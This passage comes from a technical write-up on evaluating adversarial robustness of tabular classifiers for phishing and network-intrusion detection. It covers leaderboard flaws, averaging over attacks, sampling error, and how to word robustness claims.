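The public leaderboard has the same weakness. A screenshot in the paper shows the STG networks for CTU, the botnet data, sorted by robust accuracy. The top network was adversarially trained with TVAE data and has a robust accuracy of 98.3%, but only 1.3% of its alarms are real botnet traffic. An undefended STG network a few places lower has a robust accuracy of 95.3%, and 98.2% of its alarms are real. Anyone choosing a model from such a list should first exclude models with too many false alarms to be usable.

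Some of the gains from extra data also hold under larger perturbations. On URL at ε = 5, TabNet's robust accuracy falls to 0% with adversarial training alone but stays above 40% when the training includes synthetic data. This comparison still needs the false-alarm check, particularly for TabNet.

### Why an average rewards weak attacks

Suppose a strong attack leaves a robust accuracy of r, and m other attacks fail completely, leaving the clean accuracy c. The average over all of them is

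(r + m·c) / (m + 1).

With r = 0.10 and c = 0.90, the average is 0.10 for the strong attack alone, 0.50 when one failed attack is added, and 0.82 when nine are added. The model is equally weak in all three cases. An average describes an attacker who picks one method at random and gives up if it fails, but a real attacker can try another.

Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look less effective. In the TabTransformer example at the start of this section, robust accuracy averaged over the two attacks rises from 45.7% to 57.3%, a gain of 12 points, compared with 48 under CAA alone. The average rises less because robust accuracy under the attack that ignores the constraints falls from a misleadingly high value.

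CAA avoids this because it reports the worst case for each row. Simonetto and colleagues designed it so that others can add attacks to the sequence.

### Training trees on Square Attack

Rajhans and Khawarev tested a similar defence on tree ensembles, which have no gradients for PGD to follow. They attacked training rows with Square Attack at the full budget of 0.30, added the perturbed copies to the training data in a number equal to 25% of the training set, and retrained. They measured the Robustness Index under Square Attack, ZOO and HopSkipJump before and after retraining.

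After retraining, the index for XGBoost on phishing data rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. Under ZOO, the index fell from 0.977 to 0.928. ZOO hardly works on XGBoost and its original score was far too high, so that fall doesn't mean the model became less robust. Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that retraining made the model's output smoother, which would make it easier for ZOO to estimate gradients.

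The improvement under the strongest attack may be smaller than 0.383. In the main results, the undefended model had an index of 0.653 under HopSkipJump. If that index stayed the same after training, HopSkipJump would be stronger than Square Attack, and the improvement would be 0.653 − 0.372 = 0.281.

It is also unclear how much of the gain would apply to real web pages, because Square Attack may have used fractional values that no page can have. Training on these values may only move a tree's thresholds further from 0 and 1. This would fit XGBoost's final index, which was close to the undefended random forest's 0.769. Repeating the test with only valid feature values would show whether the training helps against rows that real pages can produce.

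**Random forest on UNSW-NB15.** With the defence, the index on this network traffic data rose from 0.184 to 0.340 under Square Attack and stayed at 0.844 under HopSkipJump. The unchanged score is weak evidence that the defence failed to transfer, because even without the defence HopSkipJump missed most of the rows that Square Attack could break.

Training improved accuracy under Square Attack, but only to a limited extent. Before training, accuracy was close to zero at budgets of 0.167 and above. Afterwards it was 0.32 at a budget of 0.167 and 0.07 at 0.30. Accuracy still collapsed after training, but at a larger budget, and allowing the attack more than 150 queries might lower that budget again.

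The exact zero under HopSkipJump is also worth checking, because it could be a coincidence or the evaluation may have reused the old scores. With 120 rows and ten budgets, one changed decision at a middle budget would move the index by about 0.001, so the retrained forest made almost exactly as many correct decisions as the old one, even though its clean accuracy had fallen by 0.007.

For XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, the index rose under all three attacks, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump. Rajhans and Khawarev take this as a sign of real improvement rather than resistance to one attack. Gains under attacks not used in training are better evidence of this than a gain under Square Attack alone, but these gains are small.

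For the random forest on phishing data, the index fell from 0.769 to 0.720 under Square Attack and fell slightly under the other two attacks. The paper attributes this to training at the full budget, which it considers too aggressive for a model that was already moderately robust. That may be right, but it makes sense to check first whether the fall is larger than chance alone would produce.

### How much chance can explain

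If an attack leaves a robust accuracy of p on n randomly chosen rows, the 95% sampling error is about

± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

It is largest at p = 0.5, where it is 5.7 points for the 300 rows used with ZOO and Square Attack and 8.9 points for the 120 rows used with HopSkipJump. The formula also gives an upper limit for the Robustness Index, because each row contributes a number between 0 and 1.

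For a difference between two scores from separate samples, the variances add:

± 1.96 √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂).

The table applies this to the Square Attack training results. For XGBoost on UNSW-NB15, the starting scores come from the main results.

| Model and data | Attack | Change in index | Sampling error | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | Square Attack | +0.383 | ±0.07 | clear gain under this attack |
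| XGBoost, phishing | ZOO | −0.049 | ±0.03 | clear change, but under a weak attack |
| Random forest, phishing | Square Attack | −0.049 | ±0.07 | may be chance |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | Square Attack | +0.156 | ±0.07 | clear gain under this attack |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | HopSkipJump | 0.000 | ±0.09 | too weak an attack to tell |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | Square Attack | +0.075 | ±0.08 | borderline |
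| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | ZOO | +0.045 | ±0.05 | borderline |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | HopSkipJump | +0.081 | ±0.09 | borderline |

Two of the changes are −0.049, but only the one under ZOO is clearly not due to chance, because scores near 1 vary less between samples than scores near 0.75. Even so, the ZOO change is weak evidence about robustness.

Close rankings need the same check. Rajhans and Khawarev say that the trained XGBoost (0.755) reached parity with the undefended random forest (0.769) on phishing data. The difference is 0.014 ± 0.07, so the forest could be ahead by about 8 points or XGBoost by about 5, and the result doesn't show which is better or that they are equal.

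The ranking of attacks can be just as uncertain. On NF-ToN-IoT, the gap of 0.056 between HopSkipJump and Square Attack on XGBoost has a sampling error of about 0.11.

**Comparing the same rows.** These errors are too wide if both models faced the same test rows. The evaluator can then count only the rows whose outcome changed. If b rows went from safe to broken and c went from broken to safe, the sampling error of the difference is

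± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose robust accuracy on 300 rows falls by 5 points, or 15 rows. If 15 rows became unsafe and none became safe, the margin of error is ±2.5 points and the fall is clear. If 45 became unsafe and 30 became safe, the margin is ±5.6 points and the fall may be chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart using published averages, which is another reason to save the outcome for each row.

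**Variation over seeds.** TabularBench reports the standard deviation of robust accuracy over five seeds. The seeds apparently changed only the attack and left the network and test rows the same, because the standard deviation of clean accuracy is zero. For VIME on WiDS, the standard deviation of robust accuracy is 0.2 points before adversarial training and 0.3 after, which is small compared with the gain of 1.8 points. But without pairing the rows, an evaluator would need about 5,900 attacked patients for each version of the network to distinguish that gain from zero. WiDS has only about 7,900 patients who died, and most of them are needed for training.

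Sampling error doesn't include differences between training runs. The undefended random forest on phishing data has an index of 0.793 in Rajhans and Khawarev's main results and 0.769 in their defence results, a difference of 0.024. Their five-seed check covers the gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost but not the defence. Before claiming that a training method works, an evaluator should train the model several times with it and several times without it.

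### Wording the claim

A claim should state the attacks, the budget, the rows scored and the effect on the other class. For example, a claim about TabTransformer could read: "Adversarial training with PGD raised the share of phishing addresses caught under CAA from 8.9% to 56.7%, at an L2 budget of 0.5. The share of legitimate addresses flagged rose from 5.7% to 7.9%." Calling the network "robust" would be wrong, since it still misses more than four in ten phishing addresses under CAA.

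The table lists common patterns and how far a claim can go before the next test.

| Pattern in the results | Likely causes | Next test | Claim for now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst case improves and both classes keep their clean accuracy | The defence helps | A longer run, and an attack family not used in training | "More robust under these attacks at this budget" |
| The score rises only under the attack used in training | The defence is specific to that attack, or the other attacks are too weak to show a change | More queries or steps for the other attacks | "More robust to this attack" |
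| The strongest attack's score rises while a weak attack's score falls | The weak attack now works better | The per-row worst case before and after | The gain under the strongest attack on each model |
| Robust accuracy is high but the model flags much of the other class | The threshold moved, or the model collapsed | An undefended model with the same false-alarm rate | Both classes' figures, with no claim of robustness |
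| Clean and robust accuracy are both near zero | The model no longer predicts the critical class | A new threshold or a new training run | "Training failed" |
| A gradient attack fails but a search attack succeeds | Invalid rows or flat gradients | A count of invalid rows that fool the model | The search attack's score, as an upper bound |
| Every attack leaves clean accuracy unchanged | The model is robust, or every attack failed | The checks for a failed attack, including longer runs and larger budgets | "None of these attacks succeeded" |
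| The difference is smaller than its sampling error | Chance | More rows, paired outcomes and repeated training | "No clear difference" |
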